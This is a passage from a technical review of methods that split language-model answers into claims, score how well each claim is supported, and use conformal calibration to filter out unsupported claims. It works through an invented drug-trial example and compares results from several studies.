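| | The researchers measured it after 24 weeks | No | |
| | The trial excluded people with kidney disease | Yes | |

With large claims, the user loses the whole finding because of one wrong number. Medium claims keep the exclusion but still lose the 9 mmHg figure. Small claims lose only the duration, but they also make the score easy to inflate. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no natural stopping point, so a claim about California's plastic bag ban eventually yields "California exists". Enough claims like that would push any answer's score towards 100%.

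Large claims can also be wrongly accepted. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports a recurring error of accepting a claim with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them.

In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) try to avoid choosing a claim size. They store a core fact, in this example "A lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg", and attach its qualifiers separately, the 24 weeks and the exclusion. The checker receives all the components together but marks which one is wrong, so this sentence would score two out of three. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by 0.079 to 0.085 on average, depending on the model, compared with 0.087 to 0.090 for VeriScore. The improvement is modest, but knowing which component failed helps a system fix a claim instead of deleting it.

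### How a split can lose a qualifier

Now suppose the draft was entirely correct: "In adults without kidney disease, A lowers systolic pressure by 9 mmHg at 12 weeks." A splitter could reasonably turn this into c1, c2 and c3. All three are supported, but c1, "A lowers systolic pressure by 9 mmHg", now seems to apply to anyone who takes the drug. The restriction to adults without kidney disease appears only in c3, as a detail of how the researchers ran the trial. Splitting has made the finding broader than the evidence before the system has deleted anything.

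The checks described above could easily miss this. Tran and colleagues' program looks for names, dates and numbers, and "kidney disease" is none of these, so the split could pass even with c3 missing. Metropolitansky and Larson's test compares verdicts, and the trial report would probably support c1 with or without the restriction, so the test would count the shorter version as a success. That makes sense for fact-checking, which produces a verdict, but here the output is the text itself, and a patient with kidney disease would read the two versions very differently.

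Keeping the qualifier inside the claim it limits solves this problem. Gunjal and Durrett make the same kind of repair when they turn "All taxes must be paid by April 15" into a claim about the US. If c1 begins "In adults without kidney disease", the restriction remains even if the filter deletes c3. But if the draft had the restriction wrong, c1 would fail as a whole, including the 9 mmHg finding.

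Splitting a draft can also lose the links between facts. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a text claims that France cancelled 183 Pakistani visas because of Imran Khan's criticism of President Macron. The splitter kept the cancellations but dropped the cause, which arguably most needed checking.

### When splitting helps the checker

Hu and colleagues tested whether splitting makes verdicts more accurate. They used three splitting prompts and three checkers: a weak model called AlignScore, a stronger one from *MiniCheck* (2024), and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each checker judged a text whole or in pieces, and the researchers combined the pieces' scores into one verdict. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing gets 50%. The columns run from the prompt that made the fewest pieces to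 the one that made the most.

| Checker and texts | Unsplit | Fewest pieces | Middle | Most pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, Wikipedia claims | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| MiniCheck, Wikipedia claims | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| MiniCheck, ChatGPT answers | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ChatGPT answers | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

Splitting into many pieces helped the weak checker a little and hurt the stronger ones. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Let A(whole) be the checker's accuracy on the unsplit text and A(piece) its accuracy on the simpler pieces. Let e be the error from one search for evidence, and E the combined error from splitting and from searching once per piece. Splitting helps when

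A(piece) × (1 − E) > A(whole) × (1 − e).

As an invented example, suppose e is 5% and E is 15%. If a weak checker scores 60% on whole texts and 80% on pieces, splitting raises its result from 57% to 68%. If a strong checker scores 88% and 92%, splitting lowers its result from about 84% to 78%, because simpler text improves its score by only 4 points. Hu and colleagues didn't measure the error terms, so the formula explains the pattern but can't predict when splitting will help.

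The effect of splitting depended on the length of the text. For single claims, F1 fell steadily from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 when the claim was split into nine pieces. For texts containing nine claims, F1 rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

Other studies mostly agree that splitting does not automatically help. *MiniCheck* reports almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for smaller checkers, at two to four times the cost. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), a study of numerical claims, splitting a claim into sub-questions lowered accuracy because some of them drew the model towards side issues. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting raised F1 by 0.06 on one dataset when each piece came with its own matching evidence. Giving every piece the same evidence produced almost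 no gain there, and on another dataset splitting without matched evidence lowered F1 by 0.07.

The best claim size also depends on the checker, so *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) trains a splitter to produce claims of the size at which a given checker is most confident. The weakness of this approach is that a checker can be confident but wrong.

In these studies, the checker mostly gives one verdict on a whole text. A filter keeps some parts of a draft and removes others, so it must split the draft even if a strong checker would judge the whole more accurately. One compromise is to split the draft into medium-sized claims and show the checker the full draft alongside each one.

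### Four kinds of support score

Support scores differ mainly in what they compare a claim with. The table shows how each kind would probably rate c3 (the exclusion of people with kidney disease) and c5 (the 6 mmHg figure for B).

| Kind of score | Compares the claim with | c3 (supported) | c5 (unsupported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The trial report | High | Low |
| Stated confidence | What the model believes | Depends on whether the model knows the trial | High if the figure sounds right |
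| Agreement across samples | Other drafts by the same model | High only if most drafts mention it | High if the model keeps repeating it |
| Search | Web pages | High if a page describes the trial | High if another trial found 6 mmHg |

**Entailment.** An entailment model takes a source and a claim and estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely the claim is to follow from the source. A general language model can do the same job: Hu and colleagues used the probability that GPT-4o-mini gave to the word "Supported". Entailment is the only one of the four methods that directly measures support in a given document. Like the coverage checks, it works poorly when evidence is spread over several passages, and it can't show whether the document is right. Older entailment models also make many mistakes. When Metropolitansky and Larson labelled 80 claims by hand, one such model's labels differed from theirs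 on 32 or 12 claims, depending on its setup, while a prompted GPT-4o's labels differed on five.

The easiest method is to ask the model to state its confidence in each claim, as Mohri and Hashimoto did with GPT-4. Min and colleagues tried a similar method, asking ChatGPT whether each claim was true or false without giving it a source. This method put the share of true claims in InstructGPT's biographies at 82.1%, compared with 42.5% in human evaluation. Adding Wikipedia passages lowered the estimate to 47.6%. Newer models have more factual knowledge, but not about a trial that postdates their training data.

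Mohri and Hashimoto also scored each claim by having GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question, with more randomness, and counting how many contained it. This assumes that made-up claims are less likely to recur than claims based on what the model has learned. In their filter, this count generally worked better than stated confidence, although neither method checks claims against a document.

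Agreement therefore measures how consistent the model is, not whether a source supports the claim. If the model learned in training that B lowers pressure by 6 mmHg, c5 can appear in all five new drafts and get a perfect score. Giving the model the trial report for every draft doesn't fully solve this, because a model that regularly turns "most" into "all" can repeat that mistake in every draft. c3 may also score poorly just because some drafts don't mention the exclusion. In the running example's invented scores, both claims about B rank above c3.

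Some related methods turn each claim into a question and ask the model again. They depend even more on a good split, because a question like "When did he retire?" is unanswerable unless it's clear who "he" is.

A search-based checker writes queries for each claim, collects the results and checks whether they entail the claim. One version that Metropolitansky and Larson used makes five queries per claim and keeps the top three results from each. Search comes closest to measuring truth, which suits an open question but not the instruction "answer from this report".

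Checking claims by search can also go wrong when a claim has lost its context. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a text that calls Stephen Miller "the architect" of an immigration policy. The splitter shortens this to "Miller has been described as an architect", and the search confirms it with a page about a building architect called John Miller, so the verdict is right but the evidence is about the wrong person. Citations in the draft don't reliably show which sentences are supported either. In PerplexityAI's biographies, 36.0% of supported sentences had a citation, compared with 37.6% of unsupported ones.

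Entailment should be the main score for the trial report. Agreement and stated confidence are more useful when there is no document to check against.

### How accurate checkers are now

Liu and colleagues tested recent open-weight models in August 2026 on ClearFacts, a set of claims that come with their evidence. Without splitting, the largest version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored an F1 of 86.2%, and a smaller version scored 87.6%. On CoverBench, the hardest part of the set for both, they scored 79.0% and 81.3%. Splitting the claims before checking them lowered the overall scores to between 81.1% and 85.9%, depending on the model and method. Scores fell mainly because the checker rejected a whole claim if any piece of it failed, so it rejected more claims that were supported.

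ClearFacts is also cleaner than ordinary text. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) built it from older test sets, correcting wrong labels and moving ambiguous claims into a separate collection. Even so, Liu and colleagues checked 50 of their system's errors by hand and traced many to labels that were still wrong or debatable. In most of the rest, the system had been too strict. Some of the remaining gap is therefore disagreement about what counts as support. People disagree too. Min and colleagues' annotators gave the same label to between 88% and 96% of claims.

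The debatable cases include the slightly strengthened answers that Mohammadi's judges found hard to agree on, and a filter will have to score many of them. Small error rates per claim also matter more when a draft has several claims. If a checker were right about 90% of claims and its mistakes were independent, it would judge all six claims about drug A correctly only 53% of the time.

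## Setting the cut-off for a chosen error rate

To see that no cut-off suits the draft about drug A, we needed the column in the first section's table that shows which claims the report supports. A system in use has the scores but not that column, so someone has to choose the cut-off in advance. A developer could try several cut-offs on past answers that people have checked and keep the one that looks best, but that alone doesn't assure us that it will work on the next answer.

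Mohri and Hashimoto set the cut-off using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that puts error bounds on any model's output without assumptions about how the model works. Conformal calibration means choosing the cut-off from labelled past answers so that the error rate for new answers stays below a chosen level, written α. The error rate is the share of filtered answers that still contain at least one false claim.

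In this section, a claim is "false" if the people labelling the past answers rejected it. If answers have to come from a trial report, the labellers will reject anything the report doesn't support, so c5 counts as false even if B really does lower pressure by 6 mmHg.

### The rule

The developer picks α and then does the following:

1. Run the system on n past questions, splitting and scoring the answers exactly as it will in use, and have people label every claim.
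2. For each answer, record the highest score that any false claim received. If the answer has no false claims, record a value below every possible score.
3. Sort the n records from lowest to highest.
4. Take the record at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the half-brackets mean "round up". This is the cut-off.
5. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above the cut-off.

Each record is the lowest cut-off that would have removed every false claim from that answer. True claims don't affect the record, so the rule doesn't account for how many of them a cut-off would delete.

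Mohri and Hashimoto also keep claims that score exactly at the cut-off. Dropping these claims makes the proof slightly simpler and changes the output only when a score equals the cut-off.

A small set of past answers limits how small α can be. With nine answers and α = 0.05, the position is 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, which rounds up to 10. There is no tenth answer, so the only safe choice is to delete everything. Avoiding this requires at least 19 labelled answers for an error rate of 5%, and at least 99 for 1%.

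### A worked cut-off

Suppose a team has labelled nine earlier answers about other drug trials, and the sorted records are 0.10, 0.25, 0.40, 0.48, 0.55, 0.61, 0.66, 0.72 and 0.88. The six claims about drug A scored 0.95 (c1), 0.90 (c2), 0.62 (c3), 0.40 (c4), 0.70 (c5) and 0.75 (c6).

| Error rate α | Position | Cut-off | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6th | 0.61 | c1, c2, c3, c5, c6 |
| 0.3 | 7th | 0.66 | c1, c2, c5, c6 |
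| 0.2 | 8th | 0.72 | c1, c2, c6 |
| 0.1 | 9th | 0.88 | c1, c2 |

At α = 0.2, the reader sees the claims that A lowers systolic pressure by 9 mmHg at 12 weeks and that A beats B. The report doesn't support the second claim, c6, but the filter has worked as designed because the rule allows up to one filtered answer in five to contain a false claim.

Setting α to 0.1 removes c6 but doesn't restore c3, the exclusion of people with kidney disease, which scores lower than both claims about B. The user sees c3 only if α is raised to 0.4, which also lets through both unsupported claims about B. Calibration only chooses where to cut the ranking, so it can't correct the order of the claims.

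The strictest setting also depends on a single past answer, the one with a record of 0.88. If the highest-scoring false claim in that answer had scored 0.97, the cut-off would have been 0.97 and the filter would have deleted the whole draft.

If a system also drops c4, c5 and c6 because of their coverage labels, the guarantee still holds, since deleting more claims can't add a false one. But c3 would still fall below the cut-off of 0.72. To keep c3, the team would have to also apply the coverage labels to the nine past answers and calibrate again. This would remove some of the high-scoring false claims before step 2, and the cut-off might drop below 0.62.

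### Why the guarantee holds

The only assumption in the proof is that the past answers and the new one are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence as exchangeable if every ordering of it is equally likely. Questions drawn at random from one large pool meet this condition. The draws don't need to be independent. Draws without replacement from a small pool affect one another, but every ordering is still equally likely.

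We assume for now that no two records are equal. The new answer also has a record, which is the highest score among its false claims, though nobody knows this value when the system runs.

1. Every ordering of the n + 1 records is equally likely, so the new record is equally likely to be the lowest, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest. Each place has a chance of 1/(n + 1).
2. The filtered answer contains no false claim exactly when the new record is at or below the cut-off.
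3. The cut-off is the k-th lowest of the old records, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The new record is at or below it exactly when it takes one of the k lowest places among all n + 1.
4. The chance of that is k/(n + 1). Since k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), the chance is at least 1 − α.

Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, which gives the upper bound as well:

1 − α ≤ P(no false claim survives) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

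With nine past answers and α = 0.2, the position is 8 without rounding, so the chance that the filter succeeds is exactly 8/10. With α = 0.25, the position rounds up from 7.5 to 8, so the chance is still 80% rather than 75%. The excess matters little with hundreds of past answers. The draft about drug A has a record of 0.75, which ranks it ninth out of ten, one of the two positions where the filter fails at α = 0.2.

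Ties can only raise the chance that an answer contains no false claims, so the lower bound still holds. The upper bound may not, since all answers without a false claim tie at the lowest value. If 95% of a model's answers are already free of false claims and the developer sets α to 0.2, the filter deletes nothing and 95% stay correct. Mohri and Hashimoto add a little random noise to the scores to separate ties. Scoring claims by their agreement with five extra drafts produces many equal scores, so for that method they break ties using GPT-4's stated confidence.

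Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that conformal guarantees hold even when the scores are random noise, though the results are then useless. In claim filtering, random scores put false claims near the top of many past answers, so the cut-off rises to keep the chosen error rate, and the filter deletes most of the true claims along with the false ones.

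Developers can break exchangeability without noticing. If they adjust the scoring prompt until it does well on the labelled answers, it will do better on those answers than on new ones, and the cut-off will be too low. To avoid this, developers usually develop the scoring method on one part of the data and calibrate on another, a split that Angelopoulos and colleagues build into the procedure. Changing the model, the splitter or the kind of question after calibration can also void the guarantee.

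Two further conditions are specific to text. The first is that joining the surviving claims into prose neither adds nor removes a claim. Mohri and Hashimoto assume this, and their prompts tell GPT-4 not to add information. They also assume that a combined answer is correct whenever each of its claims is correct separately, which is riskier than it sounds once neighbouring claims have been removed.

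The guarantee also depends on what the labellers count as support. They may be experts, crowd workers or a program. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a separate verification step assigns the labels automatically, and only claims marked as supported count as factual. If such a checker regularly accepts strengthened claims, they are recorded as supported, and the system can meet its 95% target while passing many of them to readers.

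### Deletion as backing off

Conformal prediction normally produces a set of possible answers. In Angelopoulos and Bates's example, an image classifier returns a list of labels that contains the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The list is short for an easy photograph of a squirrel and longer for a hard one. A list of every possible reply to an open question would be far too long to produce or read.

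Mohri and Hashimoto avoid the list by noticing that a single statement already stands for a set. For a statement y, they define the entailment set E(y) as all the statements that imply it:

E(y) = {y′ : y′ ⇒ y}.

An output y is correct exactly when the reference knowledge y\* belongs to E(y). So if E(y) has a 90% chance of containing y\*, the output has a 90% chance of being correct, and there is no need to list the members of E(y).

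The paper's example is the question of where Abraham Lincoln was born. The full answer is Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" follows from that answer, but it would also follow if he had been born in Louisville. "Lincoln was born in the United States" follows from far more possible birthplaces. Making the answer less specific, which the paper calls "backing off", gives a larger set of possibilities that is more likely to contain the truth, but a less informative reply.

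Deleting a claim is one way of backing off. If the answer about drug A includes c6, only a report showing that A beats B could support all of it. Deleting c6 leaves claims that are compatible with a report in which A beats B, one in which B beats A, and the real one, which never tested B. Groenendijk and Stokhof's partial answers similarly leave more of the possible answers open.

The filter's last resort is an empty answer, which counts as correct because any statement implies it. The proof relies on this option, because a filter that can always return nothing can meet any target for which it has enough past answers. The proof also works for any other procedure that produces a series of replies ending in an empty one, including one that replaces an exact figure with a range instead of deleting it.

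Shortening answers only by deleting claims reduces the labelling work. A general back-off method would need people to judge each shortened version of every past answer. If each version is a selection of the original claims, people can label every claim once and use those labels to work out which versions are correct.

### The first tests, with GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method with OpenAI's GPT-4, which wrote the answers, split them into claims and joined the remaining claims back together. They used the first 50 items from each of three datasets: biographies from FActScore, real Google queries from Natural Questions, and math word problems from MATH.

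They labelled the claims by hand after finding many errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier research. They marked each claim as factual, subjective, unverifiable or false, using Google to check the facts. Factual and subjective claims passed, and the other two kinds counted as false. Unlike in a test against one document, a claim could pass if any page on the web confirmed it.

The table shows what the filter achieved when it scored claims by how often they recurred in five new drafts.

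| Dataset | Answers with no false claim, before | After filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25–30% | About 80% | About half |
| Google queries | 78% | 93% | About a quarter |
| Mathematics | 75% | About 90% | About a tenth |

A stricter setting raised the figure for mathematics to 95%. The biographies improved most because GPT-4 invented so much about little-known people. These figures date from early 2024, and other models have long since surpassed GPT-4, but they show how much text can be lost in exchange for accuracy. The filter had to discard half of a typical biography to make the rest trustworthy as a whole.

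At an error rate of 20%, the filter removed roughly half of the claims from most biographies, rather than emptying the hard ones and leaving the rest intact. It cut some much further. GPT-4's paragraph on the architect Zelma Wilson, which covered her work on sustainable design and her best-known buildings, became "Zelma Wilson was an American architect." The filter removed the entire biography of the athlete Luis Guillermo Rivera, and the reader got a message recommending a search engine instead.

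In one mathematics example, filtering produced a nearly ideal partial answer. The problem was to evaluate i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. GPT-4 correctly found that the first and last terms equal i, but it also gave i for the middle term, which should be −i. The filter removed that step and the final answer that depended on it, leaving the reader with i + i⁻²⁵ + i and one term to work out.

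To check the guarantee, Mohri and Hashimoto split each dataset in half at random 1,000 times, set the cut-off on one half and measured correctness on the other. On average, correctness was close to the target, but it varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. That spread must come partly from measuring correctness on only 25 answers and partly from setting the cut-off on only 25.

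### Why whole answers are hard to guarantee

Because one false claim makes the whole answer a failure, small error rates add up here as they do in splitting and checking. If an answer has twenty claims, each is 98% likely to be true, and the errors are independent, then the chance that all twenty are true is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

A third of such answers would contain a mistake. For 90% of them to be free of mistakes, each claim would have to be about 99.5% reliable. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) uses the same independence assumption to study the best possible filter. With that assumption, the requirement on the whole answer applies to the product of the separate claims' probabilities. The best rule is again to apply a cut-off to each claim, if the claim's score is its true probability.

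Real errors aren't independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name will get many facts wrong in one biography and few in the next. When errors cluster like this, more answers have no errors than if the errors were independent. With twenty claims, each 98% likely to be correct, the share of fully correct answers could be anywhere from 60%, if no two errors ever fell in the same answer, to 98%, if all twenty claims were always right or wrong together. The conformal rule requires no assumption about how errors cluster, because it counts failures by whole answers.

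The drawback of this strictness is that one confident mistake determines the value recorded for a past answer, however good the other nineteen claims were. If more than a share α of past answers contain such a mistake, the cut-off has to rise above many of these mistakes' scores.

### Allowing some false claims

Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a looser version, which guarantees with probability at least 1 − α that at least a fraction a of the surviving claims are true. Setting a to 1 gives the original rule. Lower values require a different definition of the record, as the draft about drug A shows.

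| Cut-off | Claims kept | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | c1, c2 | 100% |
| 0.72 | c1, c2, c6 | 67% |
| 0.65 | c1, c2, c5, c6 | 50% |
| 0.60 | c1, c2, c3, c5, c6 | 60% |
| 0.30 | All six | 50% |

Suppose the developer wants at least 60% of the surviving claims to be true. A cut-off of 0.60 meets this requirement for this draft. The higher cut-off of 0.65 doesn't, even though it seems safer, because it removes a supported claim that 0.60 keeps. Mohri and Hashimoto therefore record the lowest cut-off that meets the requirement along with every higher one, which here is 0.70. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

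They tried this with *a* = 0.7 for biographies, 0.9 for Google queries and 0.8 for mathematics. The filter removed fewer claims than before, though they describe the gains as small.

*IntroConformal* (2026), which filters claims about images, instead aims to limit the average share of false claims among those kept. This guarantee is much weaker than one for whole answers. The twenty-claim answers above have an average false share of 2%, so they would meet a 5% limit without any filtering, even though a third of them contain an error. A 10% limit would allow two false claims in every twenty-claim answer.

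A limit on the average is also harder to prove. Conformal risk control, the standard extension of conformal prediction to averages, assumes that a stricter setting never makes the error larger. The table shows that the false share violates this assumption. A simple fix is to replace each answer's false share with the largest share found at that cut-off or any higher one, but this makes the filter delete more than necessary.

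Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead average the false share over all the past answers first. They start from the highest cut-off and work down, adding one imaginary answer with the worst possible result to stand in for the new one, and stop before the average exceeds α. Their guarantee is

average false share ≤ α + Kε.

K measures how sharply the share of false claims can change as the cut-off moves, and ε measures how far the chosen cut-off shifts when a different answer replaces a past answer. The extra term can matter for short answers, because removing one claim out of three changes the share a lot.

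Prinster and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, using existing answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. They tried limits from 0.5% to 10% over 25 random splits of the data, and the average false share never exceeded the limit. The filter kept at least as many true claims as the simple fix and another established method did, and often many more.

The better guarantee depends on how people use the answers. Somebody who skims hundreds of summaries and checks the important points may accept a low average error rate. A patient who reads one reply about drug A has more reason to want all of it to be right. But both guarantees, like FActScore, weight every claim equally, so an error in c2 would count as much as one in c6, even though c6 could decide which drug the patient takes.

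### What the guarantee leaves out

According to *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), filtering should produce an answer that is still useful for the query and whose statements are all correct at the user's chosen level. The cut-off depends only on correctness, so the guarantee does not cover usefulness.

The error-rate guarantee doesn't ensure that the remaining claims are relevant. One of Mohri and Hashimoto's mathematics problems asked for the sum of all integers that satisfy |x| + 1 > 7 and |x + 1| ≤ 7. The integers are −8 and −7, so the answer is −15. GPT-4 gave them as −7 and 7. The filter removed that false claim but kept the next one, that the sum of −7 and 7 is 0. This is true but no longer relevant to the problem, and a student would probably take 0 as the answer.

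The guarantee doesn't cover completeness either. In another problem, GPT-4 had to work out how many treeks weigh as much as one squig, given how the weights of these imaginary creatures compare with each other and with a third kind, goolees. It set up the equations correctly but then made an algebra mistake. The filtered reply stopped just before the mistake, with a correct equation but no numerical answer. This counts as a success, as would an answer about drug A that never mentioned kidney disease.

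When the target error rate is strict, many of the answers counted as successes can be empty. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) reports tests of recent and older models at several targets. At a target of 5%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna gave a non-empty answer to only 17.23% of the questions from Natural Questions. The best result at that target came from the much older Llama 3.1 8B on a trivia dataset, where about 40% of the answers were still empty.

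Among GPT-6 Luna's non-empty answers, 89.14% were fully supported, compared with 65.33% before filtering. This is below the 95% target, but the target applies to all questions, including the 83% that got an empty reply. If empty replies count as successes, about 98% of results had no unsupported claims, which meets the target. A user who received an answer still had an 11% chance of finding an unsupported claim in it. A developer who publishes the 95% figure should therefore also publish how often the system gives an answer and how often those answers are fully supported.

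The guarantee is also an average over the sets of past answers that the developer might have collected. A different set of the same size would give a different cut-off and a slightly higher or lower true error rate. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for how much it varies. With nine past answers and α = 0.2, an average of 80% of future answers are free of false claims, but about one set in five would produce a cut-off that leaves fewer than 70% free of them. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest around 1,000 labelled examples for most purposes, which for long answers means labelling many thousands of claims. With 1,000 examples and α = 0.1, the share of correct results usually falls between 88% and 92%.

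Finally, the 80% is the success rate over many questions of the kind used for calibration, and it doesn't apply to any particular question. The failures can all occur on one kind of question or for one group of users. Angelopoulos and Bates note that a guarantee for every individual input is impossible in the most general case. If the filter at α = 0.2 returns "A lowers systolic pressure by 9 mmHg at 12 weeks, and A beats B", the user can't conclude that this reply has an 80% chance of being right. Comparisons with an untested drug may be wrong far more often than other answers, and the nine past records don't show which kinds of question they came from.

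## Testing the filter on new groups, shifted data and hard cases

A filter can reach its target on average and still fail one group of users most of the time. The success rate is the share of filtered answers with no false claim. Suppose that out of 100 users, 80 ask whether a single drug works and 20 ask which of two drugs is better. If the filter succeeds for 92% of the first group and 32% of the second, its overall success rate is 80%, which is all that setting α = 0.2 guarantees.

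Measured gaps are smaller than this but easy to find. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, sorted thousands of generated biographies by views of the subject's Wikipedia page. When they used a single cut-off for all of them, the error rate varied with the subject's popularity. In a similar comparison by Noh, Lee and colleagues, in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Mohri and Hashimoto's filter had a target of 80% and succeeded on 74% of biographies of the least-viewed people and 85% of biographies of the most-viewed.

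The likely reason is that models generate more false claims about obscure people, and some of these score as high as true claims. A cut-off computed from everyone's records is then too low for obscure people and too high for famous people, so the filter deletes true claims about famous people unnecessarily.

The simplest fix is to calibrate each group on its own past answers. Suppose the three highest scores among the nine past answers in the worked example (0.66, 0.72 and 0.88) came from questions that compare two drugs. At α = 0.2, the cut-off for the other six is 0.61, down from 0.72 for all nine. When a question is about A alone, the filter would now keep c3, the exclusion of people with kidney disease, which scored 0.62. But three past answers are too few to set a cut-off at that error rate, so the filter would have to delete every answer to a comparison question.

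Groups can also overlap, since the same question can compare two drugs and concern a rare disease. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) covers such overlaps and notes that scores can be accurate across all people but badly wrong within a subgroup.

### A cut-off that depends on the question

Cherian and colleagues replace the single cut-off with a function g(X), where X is a set of features of the question and the draft, such as their lengths or the number of page views. They fit g to the past records with quantile regression. For a past answer with record S, the penalty is

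- (1 − α) × (S − g) if g is below S, so that a false claim gets through;
- α × (g − S) if g is above S, so that the filter is stricter than it had to be.

At α = 0.1, a cut-off that is too low is penalized nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. Minimizing the total penalty gives essentially the ordinary conformal cut-off if g has to be the same for every question, and separate cut-offs if g can differ between groups. The groups may overlap.

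The new answer has a record too, which nobody knows. The method adds a trial value for it to the regression, refits, and uses the largest trial value that doesn't exceed its own fitted cut-off. With a little randomization, this gives

E[f(X) × (success − (1 − α))] = 0

for every function f in the family used to fit g, where "success" is 1 if no false claim survives and 0 otherwise. If f is 1 for biographies of obscure people and 0 for everything else, the equation means that the success rate within that group is exactly 1 − α. No method can promise this for every possible f without giving useless answers, so the developer has to choose in advance which groups matter.

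In the biography tests, the success rate stayed near its target regardless of the subject's popularity. The filter kept more claims about well-known people than about obscure ones. However, Cherian and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it contained up to three false claims, because a stricter standard would have given no useful guarantee for some subjects.

The paper's second contribution is a way to tune the support score so that more claims survive. The support score combines four scores: how often a claim recurs in new drafts, the model's stated confidence, the claim's position in the answer, and the probability the model assigns to "T" when asked for T or F. An optimizer adjusts their weights in small steps to increase the number of claims kept after calibration. Changing the weights also moves the cut-off, and much of the paper's mathematics is for calculating how far. On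 medical questions answered by GPT-3.5-Turbo, tuning raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39% at α = 0.1.

Tuning for retention can undo the fairness between groups if the developer checks only the average. In a test on synthetic data, an earlier tuning method produced narrower predictions but failed far more often on the noisiest cases. Cherian and colleagues avoid this by tuning with the group guarantee already in place.

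### Letting the error rate vary

Even at 39% retention, the filter removes most of the answer. Cherian and colleagues' third method therefore sets a rough target of keeping at least 70% of the claims and lets the error rate vary from question to question. It uses part of the labelled data to learn which error rate each kind of question needs, and the rest for calibration.

In one example, someone asks how often a shingles vaccine is required. With a fixed success rate of 90%, the filter deletes nearly the whole answer. The adaptive version keeps almost all of it and gives a 63% probability that what remains contains no false claim. Of the answers labelled 70% to 80%, between 70% and 80% should be free of false claims. In the tests, the probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed rates well.

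The drawback is that the system no longer guarantees any particular level of accuracy. The shingles answer has a 37% chance of containing at least one false claim, and readers can't tell from that number which claim it might be. Noh and colleagues consider this unsuitable for medicine and law. On biographies, when they set the adaptive method to keep about as many claims as their own filter, it succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 90% for their filter.

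That comparison is a little harsh on the adaptive method, which reports its lower success rate. A doctor who sees "63%" can check the answer before using it. But if the interface hides the number, the reader gets a longer, less reliable answer with no warning.

### Multiplying the scores

Noh and colleagues keep the error rate fixed and change the filtering rule. Their filter sorts the claims from highest to lowest score, multiplies the scores one by one, and stops before the product falls below the cut-off. For drug A, the running products are 0.95 (c1), 0.86 (c2), 0.64 (c6), 0.45 (c5), 0.28 (c3) and 0.11 (c4). A cut-off of 0.8 keeps c1 and c2. Lowering it to 0.6 also keeps c6, the false claim that A beats B.

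If errors are independent, the product of the scores estimates the chance that every claim kept so far is true, so the rule is stricter with long answers. If a draft has twenty claims that each score 0.95, an ordinary cut-off keeps all or none of them, but a product cut-off of 0.6 keeps nine. Calibration then proceeds as before within each group, so the guarantee doesn't depend on errors being independent.

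The scores come from three large models (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3), which often disagree about which claims are false. The system weights their scores to let through most true claims and few false ones. The table gives the success rate and then the share of claims kept, at a target of 90%.

| Questions | Single cut-off | Cherian and colleagues, fixed error rate | Noh and colleagues |
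|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 90%, 2% | 90%, 31% | 90%, 50% |
| Biographies | 90%, 1% | 89%, 11% | 90%, 25% |
| Expert questions in several fields | 91%, 13% | 85%, 17% | 90%, 15% |

The improvement is large on the first two sets and absent on the third. We also can't easily tell how much of the improvement comes from multiplying the scores and how much from using three strong models to produce them. The single cut-off kept only 2% of medical claims here but 24% in Cherian and colleagues' own test at the same error rate, so retention figures from different papers aren't comparable.

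The product rule can't correct the order of the scores either, so c3 still comes after both claims about B.

### Learning the cut-off from the wording

Both of these methods need someone to choose groups or features. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) use the question's text instead. They convert each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and train a small neural network to predict how strict the filter must be for similar questions.

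Each claim has an uncertainty score, and lower scores are better. The filter divides this score by the network's prediction for the question and compares the result with a single calibrated limit. Suppose the limit is 0.9. If the network predicts 0.5 for questions about one drug, the filter keeps claims with an uncertainty of up to 0.45. If it predicts 0.2 for comparisons, the filter keeps claims with an uncertainty of up to 0.18.

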